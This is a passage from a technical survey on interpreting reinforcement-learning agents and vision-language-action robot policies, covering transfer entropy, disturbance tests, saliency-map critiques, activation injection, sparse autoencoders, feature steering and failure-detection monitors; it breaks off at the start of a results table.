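The robot and the monkeys have similar tangling scores, but their internal patterns differ. When the monkeys reverse direction, their muscle activity goes round its loop the other way, but the activity in their motor cortex keeps rotating in the same direction. In the robot, both the torques and the recurrent state reverse their rotation. The recurrent state still avoids tangling because its loops for forward and backward walking are far apart.

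Another similarity depends partly on the directions in which the loops are viewed. In the monkeys, the loops for different speeds form a stack. The robot's loops didn't look stacked in the three directions that captured most of the variation. Rush and colleagues then searched ten further directions for the combination that best separated seven walking speeds, and the loops looked stacked along that axis. This is unsurprising, since they chose the axis to separate the speeds.

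In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) report that activity in their foraging agents resembles recordings from single neurons in foraging primates. They suggest that similar pressures lead artificial and biological agents to similar solutions.

*A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, published in *Nature* in 2024, also compared the virtual rodent directly with recordings from rats, and reached the conclusion in its title. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) corrected the article after finding a bug in their code. The bug had briefly dropped nerve impulses from the records of some cells, so their quality checks excluded cells that they had otherwise tracked well. They fixed the bug and repeated the analysis.

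Even a strong match would leave the source of the similarity uncertain. Two controllers that move similar bodies through similar strides receive similar sensory rhythms, so their activity could look alike even if they compute their movements differently. A better test would be whether the same intervention, such as silencing cells at a particular point in the stride, has matching effects in both.

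### Measuring the flow of information

Researchers can also measure how much each part of a loop helps to predict the others. A common measure is transfer entropy. With one step of history, the transfer entropy from the environment to the hidden state is

T(y → h) = I(hₜ₊₁ ; yₜ | hₜ)

This is the information that the environment's current state provides about the next hidden state, beyond what the current hidden state provides. Swapping y and h gives the flow in the other direction.

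If we add independent noise with a variance of 1 to both updates of the robot on a rail, about 1.5 bits per step flow from the robot's position to its memory, and about 0.9 bits flow from memory to position. Disconnecting the motor stops the flow from memory to position. With more variables, one could compare the flow through a walking robot's sensors with the flow through its joints, or see how both change on softer ground.

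Transfer entropy measures prediction, not influence. If we replay the robot's recorded positions to a copy of its network, the copy's memory can't affect those positions. But it still helps to predict the next one, because it resembles the memory that moved the robot in the original run. The measure above would therefore be positive from memory to position, even though memory has no influence on position in the replay. Using a longer history can fix this, but with hundreds of hidden units it requires a lot of data.

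The number of bits also doesn't show what the information is about. Beer and Williams avoided this problem in their study of evolved agents by measuring information specifically about the sizes of the two falling objects.

### Replacement or redescription

A dynamical account can seem to make representations unnecessary. The swings of the robot on a rail follow entirely from two update rules. h carries information about the robot's recent distance from the target, so we could say that h represents that distance. But we couldn't work out from this that the period is 9.5 steps, and the period changes with the motor even though the network's rule for updating h stays the same. Van Gelder said much the same of Watt's governor. The equations for a walking robot's network, legs and floor might also be enough to explain its rhythm.

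The opposing view is that the two accounts describe the same mechanism. Ger and Barak give the clearest example. Training succeeds when the eigenvalues of the coupled system fall below 1 in magnitude, which in representational terms is when the network learns to estimate velocity. The formula for the swings connects the two descriptions, because the swings can shrink only if k₂, the response to velocity, is greater than k₁.

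The network's velocity estimate can be wrong. Suppose the mass is at rest and someone suddenly shifts the position reading by 1. A network that infers velocity from changes in position should briefly push against a movement that isn't happening, in addition to correcting the apparent change in position. The full equations predict the same push, but calling the hidden quantity "velocity" is still useful because it lets us predict the same mistake in another network with quite different weights. To predict how quickly the mass will settle afterwards, we can use the eigenvalues, since the label doesn't give us that information.

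So the better description depends on the behaviour. For the simulated insects, Singh and colleagues could read the time since the last odour from the hidden state, and this time was always one of the two most useful variables for predicting the agent's actions. It may act as a clock that triggers the switch from searching for the plume nearby to spiralling. But the hidden state also changes steadily as the agent moves away from the plume, so the clock could be a by-product of the movement. One could test this by setting the hidden state to "long since the last odour" just after the agent has smelled a puff. If the state works as a clock, the agent should start spiralling at once, even though it is still close to the plume.

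## Disturbing the agent's senses, body and surroundings

A researcher would have to find the insects' clock in the network before setting it by hand. It is often easier to keep the weights fixed and change the agent's sensors, body or surroundings while it acts, so that they no longer behave as they did in training. For example, a researcher can switch off the lamp while the robots are still turning.

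### What each disturbance can show

Most outcomes have more than one explanation:

| Disturbance | If the agent copes | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or cut off a sensor | Other sensors, memory or prediction can replace it | It relied on the sensor, or the strange signal upset the network in some other way |
| Delay the motors | Its corrections are gentle enough, or it predicts where it will be when a command takes effect | It reacts to outdated observations, or predicts with the wrong delay |
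| Change the body's weight, friction or speed | Feedback corrects the movement | Its commands depend on how the old body moved |
| Move the target unseen | It searches again or has another way to sense the target | It goes to the old place, from a stored position or a fixed route |
| Erase the memory between steps | Its current observations are enough | It needed something in memory, or can't act sensibly from the erased state |

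Combining disturbances removes some of the ambiguity. For example, a robot's camera and memory can each make up for the loss of the other, so researchers should test the robot in the dark when they ablate its memory.

It also helps to compare each agent's behavior before and after a disturbance that begins partway through a run. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment that does this with 21 trained policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running body. It uses only the recorded states and actions, and measures how well they predict one another. Such measures can detect a change in the loop, but a body that has become less predictable could trigger them whatever the policy does. The paper's detection rates also exclude policies that were unstable before the disturbance.

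### A delay that exposes a prediction

Suppose a robot on a rail senses its distance x from a target and commands a movement of −x, which should bring it to the target in one step. If each movement is delayed by one step, the robot keeps responding to a position it is about to leave, and it swings back and forth forever.

Another robot remembers its last command. It adds that command to its present position to predict where it will be when the next one takes effect, and then cancels the predicted distance. Both robots start at 1:

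| Robot | Motor delay | Position at steps 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to its position | None | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Reacts to its position | One step | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 |
| Predicts its position | One step | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Predicts its position | None | 1, 0, 1, −1, 2, −3, 5 |

Removing the delay makes the task easier for the reacting robot, but the predicting robot goes out of control because it corrects for a movement that has already happened. So if an agent trained with a delay does much worse without it, the agent was probably compensating for the delay. It doesn't necessarily hold the predicted position as a separate quantity, because the predicting robot's whole rule is "minus my position, minus my last command", which a network could compute in one step.

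### A robot that has learned how it moves

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of analysis to a fast-moving physical robot over 262 navigation episodes. They asked whether the agent had learned realistic dynamics (how its body responds to commands) and how it combines predictions from those dynamics with what it senses.

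A real robot takes time to speed up and slow down, so a policy that relies on its commands taking effect at once may brake too late or turn too far. This doesn't matter if other software handles the movement, but a network that controls a fast body directly has to deal with the delay itself. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, trained agents in simulation to choose between moving forward, turning and stopping. On the real robot, standard control software carried out each choice. Agents that had trained on many buildings and then on a scan of the test building succeeded on 20 of 21 real routes.

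An agent that succeeds on a fast robot behaves in a way that suits the robot's dynamics, but it may not be predicting the robot's movements. Training might only have taught it to make gentle corrections. Janny and colleagues therefore disturbed both their agent's sensing and its dynamics, in tests that included delays and changed speeds.

Disturbances to an agent's senses and body are hard to compare, because a 10% error in a motion sensor and a 10% loss of speed are different kinds of fault. One can put them on the same scale by measuring how much each makes the result differ from what the agent has learned to expect. Suppose a command normally moves a robot 30 centimetres. If the wheels slip and it moves 27, the result is 3 centimetres from what it expects. If it moves 30 but its sensor reports 33, the report is also 3 centimetres off. If the agent performs much worse with the false report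 than with the slip, it relies heavily on that sensor. The two faults still differ, because only the slip changes where the robot actually is.

### Predicting, then correcting

Janny and colleagues conclude that the agent combines learned predictions of its own motion with what it senses, much as a Kalman filter does. A Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking something with imperfect sensors. It first predicts the new position from the last estimate and the movement since then. It then shifts the prediction part of the way towards the new sensor reading:

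estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the sensor's error. K gets closer to 1 as the prediction becomes less reliable compared with the sensor.

Suppose a robot estimates that it is 10 metres along a corridor and drives 1 metre, so it predicts a position of 11 metres. Its sensor reads 11.5. If predictions are typically wrong by 20 centimetres and readings by 40, the Kalman gain K is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 11.1 metres. If the sensor fails, the filter can continue with predictions alone, but its errors accumulate.

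Lasting disturbances affect a filter differently from an agent that only senses or only predicts. The table gives the error in each one's estimate of its position:

| Agent | Sensor always reads 1 metre too far | Robot moves 10 cm less per step than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Only senses (K = 1) | 1 metre at once | None |
| Only predicts (K = 0) | None | Grows by 10 cm per step |
| Does both (K = 0.2) | 20 cm at first, rising to 1 metre | 8 cm at first, rising to 40 cm |

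An agent that both predicts and corrects should therefore tolerate a brief sensor fault better than an agent that only senses, and weak motors better than an agent that only predicts.

These results don't show that the agent implements a full Kalman filter. A network that always used a K of 0.2 would produce every number in the last row, whereas a full Kalman filter relies less on a sensor when that sensor's modelled noise increases. To test whether the agent does this too, one could make the sensor noisy for a while, without bias, and then shift its reading by a metre. If the agent weighs its sensors by their reliability, the shift should affect it less than it would have before the noise.

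Janny and colleagues trained the agent both to navigate and to predict the goal's position relative to itself. That position changes whenever the robot moves, so the prediction objective directly encourages the network to track its motion. We therefore can't tell whether the reward for navigating would have produced the same process alone. There is some reason to doubt it, because the ForageWorld agents' positions were readable only when training required the agents to output them.

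### Erasing memory and decoding plans

Janny and colleagues also tested the agent with its memory set to zero. They conclude that the agent uses its memory to hold elements of the scene's structure and information gathered while exploring.

Erasing the whole memory makes it hard to tell which of these the agent needed. A robot that loses its memory while moving fast may swerve because it has lost information about a wall behind it or about its own speed. Recurrent networks also often start each episode with a memory of zero, when the robot is normally at rest, so zero could be a familiar state for the network but misleading when the robot is moving. To separate these effects, one could erase the memory while the robot is standing still partway along a route, and see whether it re-enters a dead end it has already explored.

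The researchers also decoded maps, the robot's pose and its future path from the memory. They say the evidence points to "somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon". As with the ForageWorld agents, a decoded path is good evidence of a plan only if it is more accurate than a prediction from the robot's current motion and view, for instance by showing a turn before the robot begins it.

An experimenter could then test the plan by blocking the decoded path just after the robot has looked away from it. A robot that follows a stored plan should continue towards the blockage until the blockage comes into view, and the decoded path should change only then.

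Janny and colleagues also found that the agent's value function relates to planning over longer distances. As with the critic in Crafter, this could simply mean that the network has learned which situations usually end well.

### Maps of what matters in an image

Many researchers disturb the image instead of the robot, to find out which parts of the view an agent relies on. A saliency map colours each part of an image by its influence on the agent's choice. Saulières distinguishes three ways to make these maps: change parts of the image and measure the effect, calculate how sensitive the output is to each part, or use the network's attention weights.

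Sadek and colleagues used the second method on their physical robots. When boxes blocked the way to the goal, the map highlighted them, and the influence of the visual input peaked as the robot turned to avoid them. The same boxes apparently mattered less when they were in view but off the route. The agent may have recognized which boxes were in its way, but those boxes were also close to the robot, and closeness alone could have made them salient. A fairer test would move only the goal and keep the boxes and the robot in place.

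Even an accurate saliency map only shows where information came from and doesn't show what the network did with it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three claims of their own by changing a game's state and letting the game draw the new image. This avoids giving the network images that the game could never produce, which can happen with methods that blur or mask pixels. Their agents had no memory and played two Atari games.

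In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the wall, or tunnel, lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which might suggest that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it became weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right. This is evidence against the agent aiming at tunnels in general, though the map might still have been accurate if the network used tunnels only on one side. The experiment also measured the highlight rather than where the agent sent the ball.

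In Amidar, the agent travels along passages while avoiding enemies, and the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score. The researchers fixed the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All of these changes reduced the agent's reward to some degree, so the score did affect its play. But the saliency of the score stayed much the same, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the maps did not show how the score affected play.

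They tested the remaining claim, that the agent pays more attention to nearby enemies, by moving enemies closer and farther away. This had almost no effect on the enemies' saliency. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would not work well on recurrent agents, because each change can remain in the agent's memory and affect later responses. Restoring a saved copy of both the game and the agent's hidden state before every test, as in the forced-action test, reduces this problem.

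### Making the task easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the use of altered games to 17 Atari games. They chose changes that should leave a task no harder for people, such as stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. An agent that had learned the right skill might still fail at a harder game, so failure at an easier one is more informative. They also tested 128 people on one variation of each of 15 games, and the people adapted far better than the agents.

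Every type of agent tested scored lower overall on the altered games, although IMPALA stayed above human level on average. Agents that work with a list of objects instead of raw pixels had the smallest drop, 20%.

Pong shows how a saliency map can mislead. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. Maps of agents trained on Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played sensibly. But when Blüml and colleagues kept the opponent still while the ball approached the agent, the agent's performance fell. They conclude that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is.

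The drop shows that the opponent's position matters, but a motionless opponent could also disrupt the network's behavior because it never occurred in training. One could instead place the opponent at a different height from where the ball will arrive. If the agent moves its paddle to the opponent's height, it is using the opponent's position to decide where to move.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to make saliency analysis more systematic by measuring how saliency changes during training. It notes that earlier studies usually examined one agent in a few situations. Measuring these changes makes agents easier to compare, but explaining a trend in the maps still requires an experiment.

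In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can calculate how sensitive each pixel is to the joystick, the memory and the game's code. The rebuilt console matches a standard emulator exactly on 64 games. Because its workings are fully known, researchers can check whether an explanation method finds the true cause of something on the screen. A method that failed this check would be hard to trust on a neural network, but passing would be weaker evidence because a console and a trained policy may process information very differently.

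### Finding what an agent keeps steady

An agent's purpose can be as hard to see as its mechanism. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a video of two people holding pens through opposite loops of a knotted rubber band. One of the two had been told to keep the knot over a dot, and so had to move their pen to offset each movement the other made. In the first study, none of about 100 viewers worked this out, and many thought the person was drawing something. Telling viewers to watch the knot hardly helped, since 5 of 40 then gave the right answer, compared with 4 of 39 who watched the pen.

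Both the drawing and the steady knot result from the same movements, but only the steady knot is the aim. Perceptual control theory, which grew out of control engineering in the 1950s and 1960s, offers a way to tell them apart. It treats purposeful behaviour as action that keeps some perceived quantity near a preferred value. To test whether an agent controls a quantity, a researcher can:

1. Choose a quantity the agent might be controlling.
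2. Apply a disturbance that would change it if the agent did nothing, and work out the expected change.
3. Measure the actual change. If it is much smaller than expected, check that the agent's actions caused the difference.
4. Repeat with disturbances that affect this quantity but not its rivals, and the reverse.

On the rail, suppose something pushes the robot by d at every step, and the robot corrects by a fraction k of its distance from the target:

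xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − kxₜ + d

If the agent did nothing, a push of 1 unit per step would carry it 20 units in 20 steps. With k at 0.5, it settles only 2 units away, where its correction equals the push. This small remaining error is consistent with control.

Step 4 matters because rival quantities often change together. Marken's *Just Following Instructions* describes a demonstration in which a person seems to control the size of a disk on a screen. Changing the surrounding disks as well reveals that the person is controlling the relationship between the disk and its surroundings.

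The same test can show what the robot with two light sensors controls. In a normal room, it keeps the lamp straight ahead and its two readings equal, so either could be its aim. If we put a dark filter over its left sensor, the robot turns right, towards the side that seems brighter, until the readings match again, and ends up facing to the right of the lamp. It keeps the readings equal even though this turns it away from the lamp, so it controls the difference between them and faces the lamp in a normal room only as a consequence.

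According to an article in The Psychologist, if an agent can hold an input at a fixed value, there should be no reliable statistical relationship between that input and the agent's actions. A well-controlled quantity hardly varies, so recordings of normal behaviour give a probe almost nothing to learn from, and a researcher might miss the quantity that matters most to the agent. Recording while something disturbs the quantity would help.

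The test finds only what an agent controls in a particular task. As *Ensoul* (2023) points out, it doesn't reveal everything the agent could control, how to change the preferred value, or how to make the agent switch to controlling something else. A robot that keeps a metre from walls during the test might stop keeping that distance when its battery runs low.

### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

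Even unlimited disturbances can't fully determine what is inside an agent. Suppose a network updates its hidden state h from an observation s, and produces an action a, by these rules:

h′ = Ah + Bs, a = Ch

Now build a second network whose hidden state is g = Mh, where M is any invertible matrix. It needs different weights:

g′ = (MAM⁻¹)g + MBs, a = (CM⁻¹)g

If the two start in matching states, they produce the same action after every possible sequence of observations, so no change to the sensors, body or room could distinguish them. Yet one might store the lamp's distance in a single unit, while the other spreads it across hundreds. The two states carry the same information in different formats, and the format would determine whether silencing one unit did any damage.

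Agents can also organise information differently and still behave alike. One robot might store the positions of a lamp, a door and a charger relative to its own body, and update all three whenever it moves. Another might store a fixed map of the room and its own position on it, then subtract its position from each target's to find the way there. If someone moved the lamp in the dark, both robots would go to its old position, and if a carpet slipped undetected beneath their wheels, both would miss all three targets.

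Editing their networks could distinguish the two robots. Changing the map-using robot's stored position should make it miss the lamp, the door and the charger by the same distance in the same direction. The other robot has no single stored position of its own to change, and changing the position it has stored for the lamp should not affect its routes to the door and the charger.

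## Evidence from large robot policies

Most vision-language-action models, the large robot policies that follow written instructions, learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward, so they inform us about reinforcement-learning agents only by comparison. An imitator learns what the demonstrator did in the situations the demonstrator met, while a reinforcement-learning agent also learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. Developers have fine-tuned some of these models with reinforcement learning, as in SimpleVLA-RL, but none of the experiments below compares a model before and after such training.

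### From images and words to blocks of movements

Developers build large robot policies by taking a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, and training it further on demonstrations so that it outputs movements. The model cuts each camera image into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a vector called a token. The tokens pass through a series of layers, where they exchange information. Each layer adds its result to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream.

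OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. Another model, π0.5, has a second, smaller network called the action expert, whose 18 layers take input from the vision-language part and produce 50 movements at once. The expert starts with random numbers for all 50 movements and refines them in ten steps, a method called flow matching.

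A robot that produces movements in blocks responds to what it sees less often, because it doesn't use new images until it starts the next block. An arm that carried out all 50 movements at 15 per second would act for more than three seconds from a single observation.

### Injecting another task's activations

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether such a model represents a task or only a path. They recorded π0.5's activations while it did task A in a simulator. They then gave it scene B and task B's instruction, and at every step replaced the outputs of two layers of the action expert with the recorded ones. The model should find the cup in the new scene if the activations represent a task such as "pick up the cup", but retrace the arm's old movements if they represent a path.

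To score the result, they compared the direction of each action with the actions from ordinary runs of both tasks:

Δ = cos(injected run, task A) − cos(injected run, task B)

The cosine is 1 if two actions have the same direction. A Δ above 0.05 counts as an override, and differences within 0.05 of zero count as ties.

| Model | Episodes | Override, ties left out | Override, ties included | Success at task B |
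|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the figures with ties come from fewer episodes and use the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the commanded action.

An override means only that the arm's movement resembled task A more than task B, not that it copied task A exactly. Random activations of the same size scored 45.5% on π0.5 over 200 episodes, so the results for GR00T and SmolVLA may be close to what any disruption would produce. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines 78.6% for injections into its action expert with 25.6% for injections into its vision-language part. When Grant and colleagues compared the shapes of whole paths for π0.5, 87.0% of 338 episodes were closer to task A.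 For long tasks the figure was 45.8%, though from only 24 episodes.

They repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e arm, with a π0.5 that they had fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without any injection it succeeded in 76.2% of 210 trials. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and another was to stack a gray block on a blue one:

| Condition | Stacks blocks when told to move the toy | Moves the toy when told to stack blocks |
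|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Random activations | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |

In the eight failures with the toy, the arm reached for it but couldn't grip it.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, even if it was empty. If the two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them in the wrong order.

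Grant and colleagues conclude that the models learn movement programs tied to coordinates in the workspace. In their account, the visual scene determines which program runs, and in models with an action expert, that component carries out the program without using the objects' positions. This would explain why these models often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres.

### How much the method guarantees

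The method largely determines the result of the test with the moved object, so the test is less decisive than it looks. The overwritten layers are the last two of 18, and the overwriting covers all 50 movement positions. After these layers, the network only converts activations into movements, without using further camera input. Grant and colleagues found that if they also reused the random numbers from the original run, the model produced exactly the original action. They reused these numbers on the physical arm, so the arm was in effect replaying recorded actions.

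A policy that tracked objects perfectly would fail this test too. Suppose a hand starts at 0, a cup is at 10 centimetres, and at each step the policy moves the hand half the remaining distance. Its last layer contains the next movement, which is 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. If we move the cup to 25 and overwrite the last layer with the earlier numbers, the hand goes to 10 and closes on nothing, although the policy would have gone to 25 without the overwrite.

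The physical arm behaved similarly. It reached the moved object when given the original task's instruction without injection. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed destination therefore comes from the injected activations. The normal policy evidently used the object's position somewhere before those last layers.

The random activations don't rule out playback, because they contain no recorded movement. Shuffling the recorded steps is a more revealing control, and in three versions of π0.5, shuffled recordings still scored between 70% and 83%. The measure can therefore indicate an override even when the movements come in the wrong order.

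Grant and colleagues also mixed recorded and live activations. With a quarter of the recording, 4 of 35 episodes resembled task A, and with half, 34 of 35 did. They applied the mixture at both layers 16 and 17, so the live scene had less influence than these fractions suggest. Since each layer adds to the stream it receives, mixing half-and-half at both layers leaves only about a quarter of the original live stream, plus half of whatever layer 17 adds. This makes the sharp change between the two mixtures less surprising.

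The comparison between models is also hard to interpret. In SmolVLA, the researchers could overwrite only what one part of each layer adds to the stream, so live information could still get past. This weaker overwriting could explain SmolVLA's lower override rate as well as the researchers' own explanation, which is that the model alternates between reading the scene and processing its own movements.

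A simple control would be to send the recorded movements to the motors with the network switched off. If the arm ended up in the same places, the 50 failures would show only that the last layers contain movements. Those layers might not even contain coordinates, because in simulation π0.5 outputs changes in position. If the arm started 5 centimetres to the left, exact playback should miss the old place by 5 centimetres.

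One could find where the network uses the cup's position by recording the same task twice, with the cup in two places, and patching activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time. After an early patch, the remaining layers could still use the live image to correct the movement. The layer at which this correction stops would show where the network has finished turning the cup's position into a movement. Patching just one block of movements and then letting the policy continue would show whether it corrects itself when it receives the next image, as with the robot on a rail.

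Runs without overwriting provide better evidence for the coordinate account. When objects were moved slightly, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one task it failed on all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive series, but succeeded on 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring series. These failures fit a policy that has memorised places. They could also come from a visual system that no longer locates objects accurately after fine-tuning, which is how another group explains similar failures on hardware. Grant and colleagues doubt this because probes can still read the relevant information, but the policy may not be using it.

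Their own experiments with instructions show how this can happen. A probe on each model's late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

### Choosing an object in a live scene

Changing the model's target and leaving it to compute the movement avoids the playback problem. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added one direction to the activations at the filler's position in an early layer of the vision-language part. The model completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. Similar edits worked in three other models but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

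The direction came from runs in the same scenes, so this experiment doesn't show whether the arm would find an object in a new place. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment that can test this. The researchers told a robot to pick up one of two objects and put it in a basket. They edited a few features of the activations for the object's name to match the other object, and randomised the positions of the objects and the basket in every trial.

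One study compared ordinary sparse autoencoders, which give each feature a single number, with a version that gives each feature several. In 60 trials with the second kind, the robot always chose the object named by the edit, and it completed the altered task in 93.3% of them. With the ordinary kind, it chose that object in 88.3% of trials and completed the task in 75.0%.

A policy that could only replay paths to fixed places could not do this. The edited activations seem to specify which object to fetch, while the rest of the network uses the live image to find it. The activations pass the test of use in a closed loop, but both objects were presumably in view, so this did not test memory.

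Different training may explain why this policy copes with moved objects better than the one in the benchmark tests. Grant and colleagues predict that more varied demonstrations will make overrides less common. However, they tested only the effect of the number of demonstrations, and π0.5 was overridden in all 54 episodes whether it had learned from 168 demonstrations or 1,693. The last layers would play back their contents in either case, so this result is little evidence for or against the prediction.

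### Good reconstructions that ruin behaviour

A sparse autoencoder is useful for explaining a policy only if its features preserve the information the policy needs. Researchers commonly check this by measuring how closely the autoencoder reconstructs the original activations. With robots, they can also replace the activations with the reconstruction and let the robot act.

Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5's action expert with reconstructions from two kinds of autoencoder. One reconstructed the activations for each of the 50 movements separately. The other reconstructed their average and wrote the result back to all 50 positions. The average success rate was 89.9% without an autoencoder, 81.3% with separate reconstructions and 3.3% with reconstructions of the average, even though the reconstructions captured over 95% of the variance.

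The high score is misleading because the second autoencoder learned to reconstruct the average, and averaging had already removed the differences between movements. If a block moves the hand 1 centimetre left 25 times and then 1 centimetre right 25 times, the average movement is zero. An autoencoder could reproduce that zero perfectly, but a hand following the reconstruction would not move.

Averaging did not harm every model. SmolVLA did about equally well with or without it, and X-VLA did better with it, at 80.4% against 50.6%. The way researchers insert the reconstruction also matters. When Grant and colleagues added only the autoencoder's edit to the original activations, OpenVLA-OFT's success with averaging rose from 0% to 73.3% in one matched test. They have no such result for π0.5, so its collapse shows only that averaged reconstructions can't replace its activations. Averaged features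 might still work for small edits.

Even separate reconstructions can fail. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested them at four layers of OpenVLA. The reconstructions captured between 91% and 99.9% of the variance, but success fell from 68.0% to almost zero at three of the layers and to 34.8% at the last. OpenVLA chooses one of 256 values for each part of a movement, so a small error can change its choice.

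The loop then makes the failure permanent. In failed runs, the model's movements typically collapsed to near zero, so the arm hardly moved, the camera image stayed the same, and the model produced another movement near zero. An open-loop replay could hide this problem because it would keep supplying new images. With π0.5, which outputs continuous values, the success rate stayed above 95% at every layer that Jin and colleagues tested.

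### Features that change at events

Autoencoders produce thousands of features, too many to test individually on a running robot, so Jin and colleagues looked for features that change at important moments. They first reduced the path of the robot's hand to a few points that, when joined by straight lines, stayed close to the real path. They then grouped these points into events, such as a grasp or a release, using the camera image, the robot's state and the progress of the task. Finally, they ranked features by how clearly their activity spiked or switched on or off at an event.

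Silencing one highly ranked feature at a time lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 19.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for features that were simply very active near events. Silencing random features made almost no difference. The timing of a feature's activity therefore helped identify features that OpenVLA uses.

This advantage disappeared in π0.5. Silencing any single feature in its vision-language part reduced success by less than 3 points. In its action expert, silencing a feature usually reduced success to almost zero, whether the feature came from a ranking based on events or one based only on average activity. The action expert evidently depends on these features, whatever they represent. Silencing features chosen for one task also reduced success on other tasks by nearly as much, so many of them may support movement in general.

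### Steering speed and height

Gentler edits can show more than whether a robot fails. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* describes a way to interpret neurons without an autoencoder. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and the researchers found which words that vector makes more likely. They grouped neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and held each group at a fixed activation while OpenVLA did ten simulated tasks.

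The robot's hand moved 27.7% farther on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. All ten comparisons were statistically significant, but effect sizes ranged from about zero to large. This is some evidence that the model uses the meanings of words to set the size of its movements. The 27.7% figure compares two edited policies, so it doesn't show how much either differs from normal behaviour.

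The researchers designed a more demanding test for a physical UR5 arm. They fine-tuned the model π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations in which the arm lifted a toy to different heights, and on 120 others that varied in speed. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the model could connect the word "high" with a high lift only through its earlier training. They compared steering against no intervention, adding the word to the instruction, and strengthening random neurons.

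Jin and colleagues changed how high simulated arms lifted a bowl. Multiplying one feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres in one task, and scaling another feature raised it by 7.2 centimetres in a second task. All 50 trials succeeded. The first feature came from the random sample and the second from a ranking, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer the rankings.

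Speed and lift height are easy to steer because the task only partly constrains them. A robot can carry a bowl to the plate by a high path or a low one, so it is unlikely to undo a change in height after its next observation. But if an edit moved the hand 6 centimetres away from the bowl, the robot would either correct the error or fail the task. Success at steering height therefore doesn't imply that the same method could redirect a robot to another object.

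Jin and colleagues tried something closer to this on a physical Mobile ALOHA robot, which was told to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features in a late layer left its hand farther from the chips it was told to approach. Results at earlier layers were noisier. The researchers kept the edits small because strong ones could have caused dangerous movements, and they did not reliably control which colour the robot approached.

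### Detecting failures from named features

Researchers can also use features to warn of failures without changing the features. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) began with a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was strongly active, and kept the name only if this also held in new runs with at least 90% precision.

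They then held each feature named for a movement at a high value to test whether it affects the policy's actions. In OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

In π0.5, the feature named for movement in one direction pushed the arm the opposite way. Holding it high cut the share of steps in the named direction from 36% to 6%, while holding random features high gave a share of 48%. Ahmed and colleagues think the name still identifies something the policy uses to act, but an operator who relied on the name would steer the robot the wrong way.

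Their monitor records which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. A simple statistical model then scores the risk of failure. In the table, a score of 1 means that every failed run looked riskier than every successful one, and 0.5 is chance. The comparison monitor uses all the activations, without names:

| Test | Named features | False alarms | All activations | False alarms |
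|---|---|---|---|---|
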